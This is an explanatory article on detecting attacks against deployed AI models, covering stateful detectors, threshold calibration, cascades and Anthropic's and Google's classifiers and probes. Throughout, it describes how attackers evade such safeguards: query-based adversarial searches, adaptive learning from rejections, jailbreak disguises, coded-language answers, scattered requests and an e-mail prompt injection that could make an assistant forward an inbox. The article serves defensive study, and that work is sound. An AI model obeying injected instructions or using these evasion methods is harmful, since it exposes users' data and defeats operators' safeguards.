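# Detecting attacks on deployed AI models: real-time and offline, stateless and stateful detectors

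## What an attack detector sees and what it decides

Companies that deploy AI models usually keep them on their own servers. Customers send queries over the internet and get back answers, such as a label for a photograph from an image classifier or a few paragraphs of text from a large language model. A query is one input or, for a language model, one request. Some customers attack the model by trying to fool it, copy it, or get help that its developer trained it to refuse. An attack detector is software that tries to identify these attackers from what the service records, mainly the queries, the answers and the accounts.

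Suppose someone opens an account with an image-classification service and uploads a photograph of a dog, which the service labels correctly. Over the next few hours, the same account sends several thousand more images that all look to a human like the same photograph. The suspicious thing is how similar the images are to one another, since each on its own could be a customer's snapshot with a little camera noise. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector based on this pattern, on the hypothesis that ordinary use of a classifier does not produce long runs of nearly identical inputs.

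The model's logged answers can also be evidence of an attack. Many classifiers return a probability for each possible label. An attacker uses earlier answers to choose each new image, so the probabilities should be correlated over time, as Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) observe in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*. They want this second signal because innocent customers also send near-duplicates. For example, the operator of a surveillance camera submits many frames of the same corridor. Lee and colleagues expect the probabilities for such frames to vary independently. That seems optimistic for a scene in which the light fades slowly, but they are surely right that similarity alone is weak evidence of intent. They also describe an existing method that counts how often the model's two most probable labels are nearly tied, because an attacker spends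 much of the time near the boundary where the label changes. However, by the time an account has made many such queries, the attacker may already be close to success.

### What the person with the dog photograph is doing

The attacker's goal is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that the model misclassifies it. For a classifier f and an original image x, a changed image x′ is an adversarial example if the distance between x and x′ is below some small bound ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x). Without the bound, a photograph of a cat would count as an adversarial version of a photograph of a dog. The change can also be physical. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes an attack in which researchers misled a sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on road signs.

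Someone with a copy of the model could calculate which pixels to alter, but a customer of a remote service sees only its answers and must work out from them which changes help. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker adds a small random change to the image and checks whether the probability of "dog" falls, say from 0.93 to 0.91. By averaging the results of many such changes, the attacker estimates the gradient, and from it the direction that lowers the probability fastest, then takes a small step that way and repeats the process. Researchers call this a score-based attack. If the service returns only a label, a tiny change usually leaves the label the same, so the attacker can instead start from an image that already gets the wrong label and move it gradually towards the photograph of the dog, checking along the way that the label stays wrong. This is called a decision-based attack.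 In both cases the estimates hold only near the current image, which is why the attacker's queries are so similar to each other.

Sources differ on how many queries this takes. Lee and colleagues say that decision-based attacks often need up to tens of thousands of similar queries, while Vassilev and colleagues say recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. Both figures could be right, since attacks vary greatly in efficiency, but a builder should plan for the lower one because a shorter search leaves fewer near-duplicates to find.

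### Four other attacks in the traffic

Language models also face other kinds of attack, such as the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give help it has been trained to refuse. In a published case that Vassilev and colleagues cite, the attacker replaced a forbidden word with a picture of the word made of keyboard characters, and a chatbot that censored the plain word gave the harmful information.

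Prompt injection puts instructions in material that the model reads during a task. For example, an attacker sends an e-mail with a hidden line telling the recipient's AI assistant to forward the whole inbox. When the recipient asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant reads the line and may obey it. This is a problem for detectors that track accounts, because the query comes from the victim's account and a ban would punish the wrong person.

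Model extraction means copying a model by training another on its answers. It is called a distillation attack when someone does it to a language model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three rival laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. Anthropic also says that distillation is a common and legitimate training method, so its use doesn't prove an attack either.

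In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, then combines the answers. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a report of real misuse in which people seeking remote jobs under fake identities asked language models for cover letters and answers to interview questions. Thousands of honest applicants ask for the same things every day. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) concludes that better classification of the current request cannot distinguish an attacker from an honest user, because both send the same request.

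### A score and a threshold

For all their differences, detectors for these attacks share one skeleton. The detector computes a number, the score s, which should be high for attacks and low for ordinary use, and it raises a flag when the score reaches a threshold τ. A stateless detector has the form

d(x) = 1 if s(x) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise,

where x is the current query. The detector may read the model's answer to x as well and still be stateless, so long as nothing else enters the verdict. According to Sun and colleagues, most language model services rely on defences of this sort.

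A stateful detector takes a second argument:

d(x, history) = 1 if s(x, history) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

A stateful detector compares each query with a history of stored earlier queries, so the same photograph of a dog can pass when it is the first of its kind and raise a flag when it is the five-thousandth. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) breaks such a detector for classifiers into parts. A feature extractor turns each incoming query into a compact representation. A similarity procedure compares that representation with those in the query store, which holds earlier queries or their fingerprints. An action function uses the resulting similarity score either to let the model answer or to take another action, such as rejecting the query or banning the account. The service can keep a separate store for each account or one store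 for all accounts. If the stores are separate, an attacker who spreads a search over many accounts leaves only a small part of it in each one.

The formula doesn't specify whether the verdict is about one query, an account, or a whole attack, and the usual measures of quality depend on which it is. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign items that it flags. If a detector flags 50 of the 5,000 queries in an attack, its detection rate is 1% counted by query but 100% counted by attack. The second figure is the one that matters if the operator closes the account at the first flag. Chen and colleagues instead count how many times their detector catches an attacker before the attack succeeds, because the attacker loses an account each time and needs money or a phone number to open another. The base rate is the share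 of all traffic that is attack traffic, so it is a property of the traffic rather than the detector. When it is very small, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than true ones.

### Where the score comes from

An anomaly detector models normal traffic and scores each item by how far it departs from the norm. It can be built without examples of attacks, which is especially useful when the next attack will be new. But many honest customers also send unusual traffic, so they can get high scores too.

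Explanation-based detectors compute an attribution, a score for how much each part of an input contributed to the model's output, and look for attributions unlike those of ordinary inputs. For example, if a classifier labels a stop sign as a speed limit sign and nearly all the attribution is on a few stickers, the attribution looks wrong even though the picture looks fairly normal.

The remaining approach is to train a classifier on known attacks. Anthropic did this for its Constitutional Classifiers, language models that check the inputs and outputs of another language model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company defined three types of use: prohibited uses, uses that touch on the same dangerous subjects but could be permissible, and clearly permissible uses. It then generated synthetic prompts and answers of each type and trained the classifiers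 on them. The middle type is included because a classifier trained only on weapons questions and small talk might well block a biology student. Such a classifier can also read a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer, instead of text. A small classifier that does this is called a probe.

A classifier trained on known attacks may miss unknown ones, and Anthropic's findings partly support this concern. Its researchers generated many variants of observed jailbreaks and trained a classifier on them. Attack success fell substantially for jailbreaks similar to those in the training data, but less for other kinds.

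A detector can use any of these sources of the score with or without keeping a history. Chen and colleagues' detector is in effect an anomaly detector that treats each run of queries as one item, and an operator could also train a classifier on whole conversations or on the records of known attackers.

### State and timing are separate choices

Online detection happens while the service is answering, in time to block or alter the answer. Offline detection works from stored logs after the answer has gone out. Working systems of both kinds include stateless detectors, which check each query alone, and stateful ones, which use history, even though checking one query is quick and searching months of logs is slow. Two of the placements below need a brief justification.

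| | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|
| **Stateless** | Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic's offline monitoring classifiers |
| **Stateful** | Blacklight, a research system for image classifiers | Anthropic's tracing of distillation campaigns |

Constitutional Classifiers monitor a model's inputs and outputs and can stop an answer in progress. Anthropic also runs other classifiers on stored traffic. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes these as more powerful because they don't have to return results while a customer waits, but they can't intervene immediately in the case they flag. Anthropic presents these offline classifiers as classifiers of harmful interactions, which suggests that they score each exchange separately. They are in the stateless row on the basis of that description.

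Blacklight shows that a detector can check past queries and still act in time. It reduces each image to a set of short fingerprints, compares them with those of earlier queries from all accounts, and refuses to classify an image that matches too closely. According to Feng and colleagues, the comparison takes about the same time however many fingerprints are stored. Anthropic's announcement about the distillation campaigns counts exchanges that had already taken place and links thousands of accounts to three organisations. That finding required stored records of many queries, though other checks may have run while the traffic was live.

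### What the attacker knows, and what never reaches the log

A white-box attacker has access to the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's answers. Many real cases fall in between, and Vassilev and colleagues call these "gray-box". For example, an attacker may know the model's architecture but not its parameters.

An adaptive attacker knows or learns how the detector works and changes the attack accordingly. This knowledge is best treated separately from white-box knowledge of the model, although Vassilev and colleagues include it there. An attacker may know nothing about the classifier's parameters but have read the paper that describes the detector, or may work out the detector's rule from which queries the service rejects. Feng and colleagues demonstrated the second approach with an attacker that began without knowing whether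 any detector was in place. By learning from each rejection, it raised the success rate against Blacklight and similar systems from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. A detection rate measured only against attackers who ignore the detector is therefore a poor forecast of how well the detector will work in deployment.

Some attacks leave no pattern in the query history for a monitor to detect. An attacker can train a substitute model for the same task on a private machine, use full white-box access to it to craft an adversarial example, and send the finished image to the real service once. This often works because different models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between labels. Chen and colleagues call these zero-query attacks and acknowledge that their detector cannot, by definition, catch them. The query log contains one image with no near-duplicates.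 A stateless detector can still score that image, but it cannot observe the search that produced it, which ran on the attacker's machine.

Lee and colleagues note that this method requires training data that closely resembles the target's, and that building a substitute for a large classifier takes a lot of computation. Some attackers train the substitute on the target's own answers, which is a form of model extraction, and those queries appear in the target's log. To defend against attackers who build a substitute without querying the target, Chen and colleagues combine their detector with a form of training that exposes the classifier to adversarial examples made on other models.

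Language model services have the same blind spot, since a person can copy a working jailbreak from a forum and paste it in once. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, which provides evidence from outside the query log. Some attackers of classifiers also don't use the systematic search described above. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation, so a detector built to recognise a long run of small, calculated changes would have had little evidence to use.

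## Setting the alarm threshold

Lowering the threshold τ lets a detector catch more attacks but also makes it flag more honest customers. To choose τ well, the operator needs to know the detector's precision, which is the share of alarms at a given τ that will be real. Precision depends on the traffic as much as on the detector.

### How many alarms are real

Let π be the base rate, D the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, all counted by query. Flagged attacks make up πD of all traffic, and flagged benign queries make up (1 − π)F. By Bayes' rule,

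precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

Suppose a service receives 10 million queries a day, of which 100 are attacks, so π is 1 in 100,000. Its detector flags 99% of the attacks and 0.1% of the benign queries. Each day it raises 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, for a precision of just under 1%. If a reviewer needs three minutes per alarm, reviewing a day's alarms takes about 500 hours, nearly all of it on benign queries.

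Expecting an alarm from such a detector to be right about 99% of the time ignores how rare attacks are, a common mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed how this affects software that looks for break-ins in computer logs. His example was a small network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the software detected every intrusion, its false-positive rate had to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same false-positive rate, 58% of the alarms were still real if it detected only 70% of intrusions, so precision depended far more on the false-positive rate than on the detection rate.

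In the example of 10 million queries, half the alarms are real when πD = (1 − π)F, which gives F = 0.0000099, or about 1 in 100,000. For nine alarms in ten to be real, F must be about 1 in 900,000. As a rule of thumb, if a detector catches nearly every attack, half its alarms are real when its false-positive rate is about equal to the base rate. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) does the same calculation for a prompt-injection detector that does very well on ordinary test data. The detector's precision falls from 89% when one input in ten is an attack to 7% when one in a thousand is.

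A detector may not be good enough even if half its alarms are real. Axelsson cites studies of people who monitor power stations, paper mills and ships, which seem to indicate that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false. He found no such experiments in computer security, but it is plausible that a reviewer who has closed ninety-nine false cases will read the hundredth carelessly. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson, in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), compare intrusion detection with more successful uses of machine learning, such as product recommendation. A shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, but a false alarm wastes an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. They also point out that an anomaly detector identifies only unusual activity, so the analyst must work out whether it is an attack.

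The precision an operator needs depends on what happens after a flag. A precision of 1% is far too low for banning accounts, but it may be fine for choosing which queries to check again. Among the 10,099 flagged queries in the example, about 1 in 100 is an attack, compared with 1 in 100,000 in the raw traffic. A second detector with the same error rates would reduce them to about 98 true alarms and 10 false ones if its errors were independent of the first detector's. They probably wouldn't be, since a harmless question about explosives is likely to trigger both. Even so, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses this principle. The first classifier uses little compute and can flag liberally because its flags lead to a closer check instead of a refusal.

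### False alarms per query and per customer

A false-positive rate of 0.1% per query sounds harmless to any one customer. But if a benign customer sends 1,000 queries and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1000 ≈ 63%.

An operator who bans accounts at the first flag would therefore ban most customers of this kind. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 per query, the probability of banning such a customer falls to about 1%.

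Errors are rarely independent, because each customer tends to send similar queries. Suppose 10,000 benign customers each send 1,000 queries a day, and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of them, which gives 10,000 false alarms a day. If these fall at random, about 6,300 customers get at least one. If they all fall on 100 security firms whose ordinary work resembles an attack, each firm gets about 100. The false-positive rate per query is the same in both cases, so the operator has to count the affected customers to see the difference.

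Running several detectors on the same item compounds errors in a similar way. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a paper on an e-mail attack competition, tested the competition's four defences on 1,000 ordinary workplace e-mails. The defences flagged 0%, 4.0%, 5.7% and 5.0% of them. If the errors had been independent, about 14% of the e-mails would have triggered at least one defence. The actual figure was 10%, so some e-mails triggered more than one, but this is still twice the 5% target the organisers had set for each defence.

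A false-positive rate means little without its unit. An AI agent may read dozens of web pages and files to finish one task, and a single false alarm can stop it. For one of its test sets, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) therefore reports both the share of items flagged and the share of tasks with at least one flagged item. The right unit for a detection rate isn't always obvious either. Axelsson used ten log records as his unit, and admits that this avoids the question of how much data a detector must examine before we can say it missed an intrusion.

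### Why accuracy and AUC mislead

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. In the example, the detector makes about 10,001 mistakes in 10 million verdicts, so its accuracy is 99.9%. A detector that never flags anything misses every attack but makes only 100 mistakes, so its accuracy is 99.999%, and an operator who compared the two by accuracy alone would choose it.

Researchers more often report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold τ varies. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even an AUC of 0.998 means that a benign query outscores an attack 0.2% of the time. With 10 million benign queries a day, 20,000 of them outscore each attack on average.

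The trouble is that AUC averages over the whole curve, including false-positive rates of 20% or 50% that no operator would accept. The part below 0.1% is a thousandth of the curve's width and can add at most 0.001 to the area. Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025), in *PromptShield*, show how much this matters. They compared prompt-injection detectors, including their own, by the share of attacks each one caught at several fixed false-positive rates:

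| Detector | AUC | Detection at 1% false positives | At 0.1% | At 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| PromptShield, largest version | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

PromptGuard has a much higher AUC than InjecGuard but catches fewer attacks at 1% false positives. Jacob and colleagues conclude that InjecGuard is better when false positives must be rare, but in their results PromptGuard leads again at 0.1% and falls behind again at 0.05%. It is therefore safest to ask for the detection rate at the false-positive rate one intends to use. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also evaluates detectors at fixed low false-positive rates, because benign prompts often make up most real traffic.

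PromptShield's lead is large, but the test favoured it. The same team built the benchmark and the detector, and many of the attacks in the training and test sets come from the same four templates, though with different wording. Such results can vary a lot between datasets. Meta, which makes PromptGuard, had reported that it detected 71% of attacks at 1% false positives on Meta's own data, compared with 12.8% here. The strictest false positive rate in the table, 0.05%, is still fifty times the rate at which half the alarms would be real in the example.

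### Calibrating on benign traffic

To calibrate a detector, the operator collects benign queries that were not used to train it, scores them, and sets the threshold τ so that only the target share of them score τ or higher. For a target of 1 in 100,000 and a sample of a million benign queries, τ is the tenth-highest score.

The benign sample has to be large because the threshold depends on its few highest scores. *PVDetector* (2026), a detector for AI agents with a narrow purpose, aims for at most 1% false positives and sets its threshold on 100 benign queries. If an operator sets the threshold τ just above the highest of 100 benign scores, the true false-positive rate will exceed 3% about one time in twenty. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the operator needs about 300,000 benign queries with no false alarms.

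A sample from real logs also contains some attacks. At the base rate in the example, a million logged queries include about ten, which is the number of flags the target allows. If those ten have the highest scores and the operator mistakes them for benign queries, they will count as all of the allowed false alarms, and any higher threshold will miss some of them. People therefore need to read the highest-scoring queries in the sample before setting the threshold.

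Calibration and testing should also use different data. Jacob and colleagues chose their thresholds on the test data and say they should have used a separate validation set. *Passing the Test You Trained On* also chooses its thresholds on the test data and notes that this favours the detectors, because a working service must choose its threshold in advance.

The target should depend on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a strict threshold gives 60 true alarms and 100 false ones a day, while a loose one gives 99 true and 10,000 false. The loose threshold catches 39 more attacks but adds 9,900 false alarms, so it is better only if missing an attack is more than about 250 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator guarding against bioweapons might accept that trade, but one guarding against spam probably shouldn't. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues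 (2026) choose thresholds for Google's misuse detectors similarly, by minimising a weighted sum of the errors that gives the most weight to false alarms on harmless traffic.

Chen and colleagues set their image detector to a 0.1% false-positive rate and note that practical use may require a lower one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 0.38% more refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Cunningham and colleagues report that their later system flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a trial. These last two figures have different units, and the 0.05% includes any correct flags, so it isn't strictly a false-positive rate. In a service with 10 million queries a day, flagging 0.05% would produce 5,000 flags a day. That is probably tolerable if each flag leads to one refused answer, but not if each needs a human investigation.

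### When the traffic changes

Calibration holds only while benign traffic stays similar to the sample. A change in that traffic, called drift, can change the false-positive rate even though τ stays the same. Drift can happen when a new business customer arrives or an app starts sending data in a different format.

At a fixed threshold, Shire and Kim's best detector flagged 1.2% of benign prompts in the ordinary test set, 31% of benign prompts on security topics from public collections, and 72% of similar benign prompts wrapped in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. They designed the harder sets to provoke false alarms, so these rates aren't forecasts for an average service. But a company that sells a coding assistant to security engineers could see traffic much like this.

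Detectors can also fail on long inputs. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs generalise poorly to long ones. In *LongPIBench* (2026), which tests detectors on long documents such as papers and résumés, two of the nine detectors flagged every benign document. Two others flagged none, but they also missed every attack.

Drift isn't inevitable. The thresholds in *LLMail-Inject* came from fairly short calibration sets and still gave false-positive rates close to the target on the workplace e-mails. But evaluators can easily leave drift untested. Axelsson noticed that in a large evaluation for the US military, detection rates fell sharply on new attacks while false alarms did not rise. He suspected this was because the organisers had varied the attacks but not the background traffic.

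An operator can watch for drift in the false-positive rate with little effort by tracking the overall flag rate. The two are close when attacks are rare, because almost every flag is then a false alarm. If the flag rate doubles overnight, the cause may be a change in benign traffic or a wave of attacks, and someone has to read a sample of the flagged queries to find out which. Regular recalibration on recent traffic helps with slow changes, but a patient attacker can exploit it. Axelsson warns that an attacker can teach an anomaly detector that illegitimate activity is normal.

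Recalibration also can't fix a detector that scores many benign prompts as high as attacks. In one of Shire and Kim's training runs, about a third of the benign prompts in the hard set scored 0.9 or more, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging them would miss many attacks. Retraining on 419 harmless prompts about security almost eliminated false alarms on similar prompts, but the false alarm rate on prompts from public collections stayed at 31%. Training on examples from the service's own traffic might work better, though Shire and Kim didn't test this. They also found that the best threshold for the same design ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across five training runs, so an operator should recalibrate after every retraining.

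### Adding up weak evidence

A strict threshold on single queries misses an attacker whose queries are all only mildly suspicious. A lower threshold would catch that attacker along with thousands of honest customers. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the dilemma for users of a computer system: acting on every signal is costly because hackers are rare, and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding when to respond. The simplest way for a detector to accumulate evidence while it waits is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method from factory quality control. For each account, the detector keeps a number S, which starts at zero, and updates it after every query:

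S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + s_t − k).

Here s_t is the score of the account's latest query, and k is an allowance set between the typical score of an honest user and that of an attacker. The detector raises an alarm when S_t reaches a limit h. For example, let k = 0.4 and h = 1:

| Query | Honest user's score | Honest user's S | Attacker's score | Attacker's S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
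| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.2 (alarm) |

The honest user sent the most suspicious query, with a score of 0.8, but S soon returned to zero. The attacker's queries never scored above 0.7, but the sixth still set off the alarm. In general, an attacker whose average score m is above k reaches the limit h after about h/(m − k) queries. The zero in the formula keeps S from becoming negative. Without it, a thousand innocent queries with an average score of 0.2 would take S down to −200, and an attacker who then took over the account could misuse it for a long time without setting off the alarm.

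Bayes' rule shows roughly how much evidence an alarm should require. Suppose 1 account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and a certain kind of query is ten times as common among attackers as among honest users. One such query raises the odds that an account belongs to an attacker from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Five of them, if they are independent, make the odds even. An operator who can estimate these ratios can use their logarithms as the scores and set k to zero, so that adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

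The independence assumption is as doubtful here as it was for false alarms. A security teacher whose queries always score about 0.5 would reach the limit in the example after ten queries, and this would happen every term. Even a typical customer who sends enough queries will eventually have a run of high scores by chance. The operator should therefore calibrate h on the complete histories of benign accounts and express the false-positive rate per account over a stated period, such as a month. An attacker can keep S low by mixing in harmless queries, which slows the attack, or by moving to a new account, where S starts again at zero.

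## Choosing when the detector runs: before, during or after the answer

Operators run detectors both before and after the model answers. Detecting an attack before the answer can prevent the harm. A detector that runs a week later can only help the operator find the account and stop the next attempt, but it can analyze the complete answer and weeks of surrounding traffic.

### Four positions

The earliest option is an input check, which runs before the model starts to answer. The detector reads the prompt and any earlier turns of the conversation, and it can block the entire answer. The customer has to wait for the check, but the wait can be very short. A probe adds almost no delay or computation, because it only reads activations that the model produces anyway when it processes the prompt. The main weakness of an input check is that it can only predict whether the answer will be harmful.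 A request that looks harmless may lead to a harmful answer, and the model may refuse a request that looks like an attack.

A detector can also check the output as it streams. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most chat services send each token to the customer as soon as the model generates it. A streaming detector updates its score every few tokens and stops the answer when the score reaches the threshold τ. It checks the harmful text itself, but the customer keeps whatever was sent before the stop. It also has to process each answer as fast as the model produces it, which usually takes more compute than an input check. An operator could hold back each answer until the check is complete, but the customer would see nothing until then. An image classifier's whole answer is one label, so there is little reason not to wait for the check.

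A detector can run in parallel, while the service sends the answer at full speed, and act when its verdict is ready. The customer notices no delay, so the operator can use a slower and better detector. But if the model produces 50 tokens a second and the verdict takes four seconds, another 200 tokens, or about 150 words, reach the customer before the detector can act. The operator can still cut off the rest of a long answer, block the next request, or stop an AI agent before its next action.

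A short delay in stopping a flagged answer can make a detected attack look like a complete success. When Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its classifiers, one of them seemed at first to have found a jailbreak that worked on every forbidden question. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, a fault in the deployment had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, or about a hundred words, after the output classifier flagged an answer.

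The last position is a batch job over stored logs. The detector can read everything the service has kept, including the account's history and the traffic of other accounts. It produces a verdict hours or weeks after the answer, so it can prevent harm only from later answers. The operator controls the cost by choosing how much traffic to sample and how large a model to use.

### How Anthropic trains its online classifiers

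Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented online system for a large language model service. The 2025 version has one classifier for inputs and another for streaming outputs. Their synthetic training data starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted subjects, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes the examples, and the researchers produce more by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques. They also use a model to generate new attacks from descriptions of old ones. If a new threat appears, the developer can edit the constitution and generate a new training set without waiting for real attacks.

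The output classifier has a harder task than the input classifier because it has to judge unfinished text. Each complete training answer is labelled as harmful or not, and the researchers train the classifier to predict that label from the first token, the first two tokens, and so on up to the full answer. At each point in a live answer, the classifier therefore estimates the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. The service stops the answer as soon as this estimate exceeds the threshold.

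The service can't undo a stop, so an answer's highest score at any token is the one that counts. The researchers gradually shifted the training towards this maximum and found that doing so improved performance. Using the maximum also affects calibration, because a long harmless answer has more chances to cross the threshold than a short one. An operator should therefore measure false positives on complete answers of realistic length.

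Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype, and about 183 actively took part. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unfit for deployment.

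A later version increased the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of the jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. However, the paper's evidence from determined human attackers comes from the earlier prototype.

### Judging the whole exchange

Cunningham and colleagues describe two methods people used when they attacked the two-classifier design for longer. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a harmful request through a long, otherwise harmless text, where the input classifier did not detect them. Others got the model to answer in coded language, for example with innocent names in place of dangerous chemicals. The output classifier received only the answer, which read like a text about food flavourings.

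These disguises can also make the model less useful. In one test, Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of hard science questions correctly when asked plainly, but only 32% and 49% under two of these disguises. The large difference between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

Anthropic addressed this with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt when scoring the answer. Coded language is much easier to recognise next to the instructions that set up the code. The researchers compared the two designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 queries against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, so the rate fell by about half.

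With such small counts, this could easily be luck. If both designs were equally robust, a split of the 15 vulnerabilities at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about one time in four. But the time attackers needed also suggests that the exchange classifier is more robust. Four attacks on the old design got answers to all eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives, and the attackers reported an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run, so Anthropic then looked for savings.

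### The arithmetic of two stages

A two-stage detector, or cascade, runs a cheap detector on all traffic and an expensive one only on what the cheap detector flags. If the cheap stage costs c₁ per query, the expensive stage costs c₂, and the cheap stage passes on a share p of the traffic, the average cost per query is

C = c₁ + p·c₂.

Suppose the first stage uses 1% as much compute as the model itself, and the second stage uses 25%. If the first stage passes 5% of the traffic to the second, the total is 1% + 0.05 × 25% = 2.25%. Running the second stage on all traffic would use 25%, about eleven times as much.

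The amount of compute saved depends on p, which can change with the traffic. If a new customer's harmless security questions raise p from 5% to 20%, the compute overhead rises to 6% and four times as many queries have to wait for the compute-heavy stage. An operator therefore needs spare capacity for days when the traffic changes.

A cascade also misses every attack that its first, less compute-intensive stage misses. If the first stage flags 95% of attacks and the second stage flags 90% of those, the cascade detects 85.5%. The first stage should therefore have a low threshold. In its first cascade, Anthropic set this threshold so that the first stage flagged the vast majority of attacks in its internal test data, which sent about 10% of all traffic to the second stage.

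The cheap stage in that cascade was a language model that cost about a third as much as the expensive one. The cascade therefore cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much per query as the expensive stage alone. The cheap stage accounted for over three quarters of that, so the obvious next step was to replace it with a probe.

A probe needs several orders of magnitude less computation than even a small language model. The researchers estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 400,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion. With a probe as the first stage, c₁ is close to zero. The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the formula gives 0.055 times the computation needed to run the second stage on all traffic. This is about an eighth of 0.43, which matches the roughly eightfold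 reduction the researchers report.

To train a probe for use during streaming, the researchers gave more weight to the tokens where the probe's score was highest. If they had labelled every token in a harmful answer as harmful, the probe would have learned to flag the polite introductions that some of these answers open with. The weighting let it score those introductions as harmless without penalty. The researchers also averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time so that one odd word wouldn't trigger an alarm. Attack success was lowest when they used both changes.

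In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe scores every exchange, and a high score triggers a classifier. The system then decides using a weighted sum of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe. Combining the scores works well because the mistakes of the probe and the classifier tend to overlap less than those of two language model classifiers. The compute figures in the table are relative to the old two-classifier design, which is set to 100.

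| System | Compute cost | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities per million attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The clearest result is that the new design uses much less compute. If the old design added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as the 2025 version did, the new one adds less than 1%. This is a rough estimate because the two papers used different implementations of the old design.

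Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but they measured the old design at 0.073%, so the fall in refusals is smaller than that comparison suggests. The final system also refuses slightly more traffic than the two before it.

The final system does best in the last column, but its rate of 5.1 per million is based on one vulnerability found in about 198,000 queries, over an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. No attack got this system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks of this kind for the earlier cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort.

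### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has also put probes into production to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes described by Kramár and colleagues read only the input. Cybersecurity is difficult for a detector because a defender asking how a famous break-in worked may use almost the same words as an attacker.

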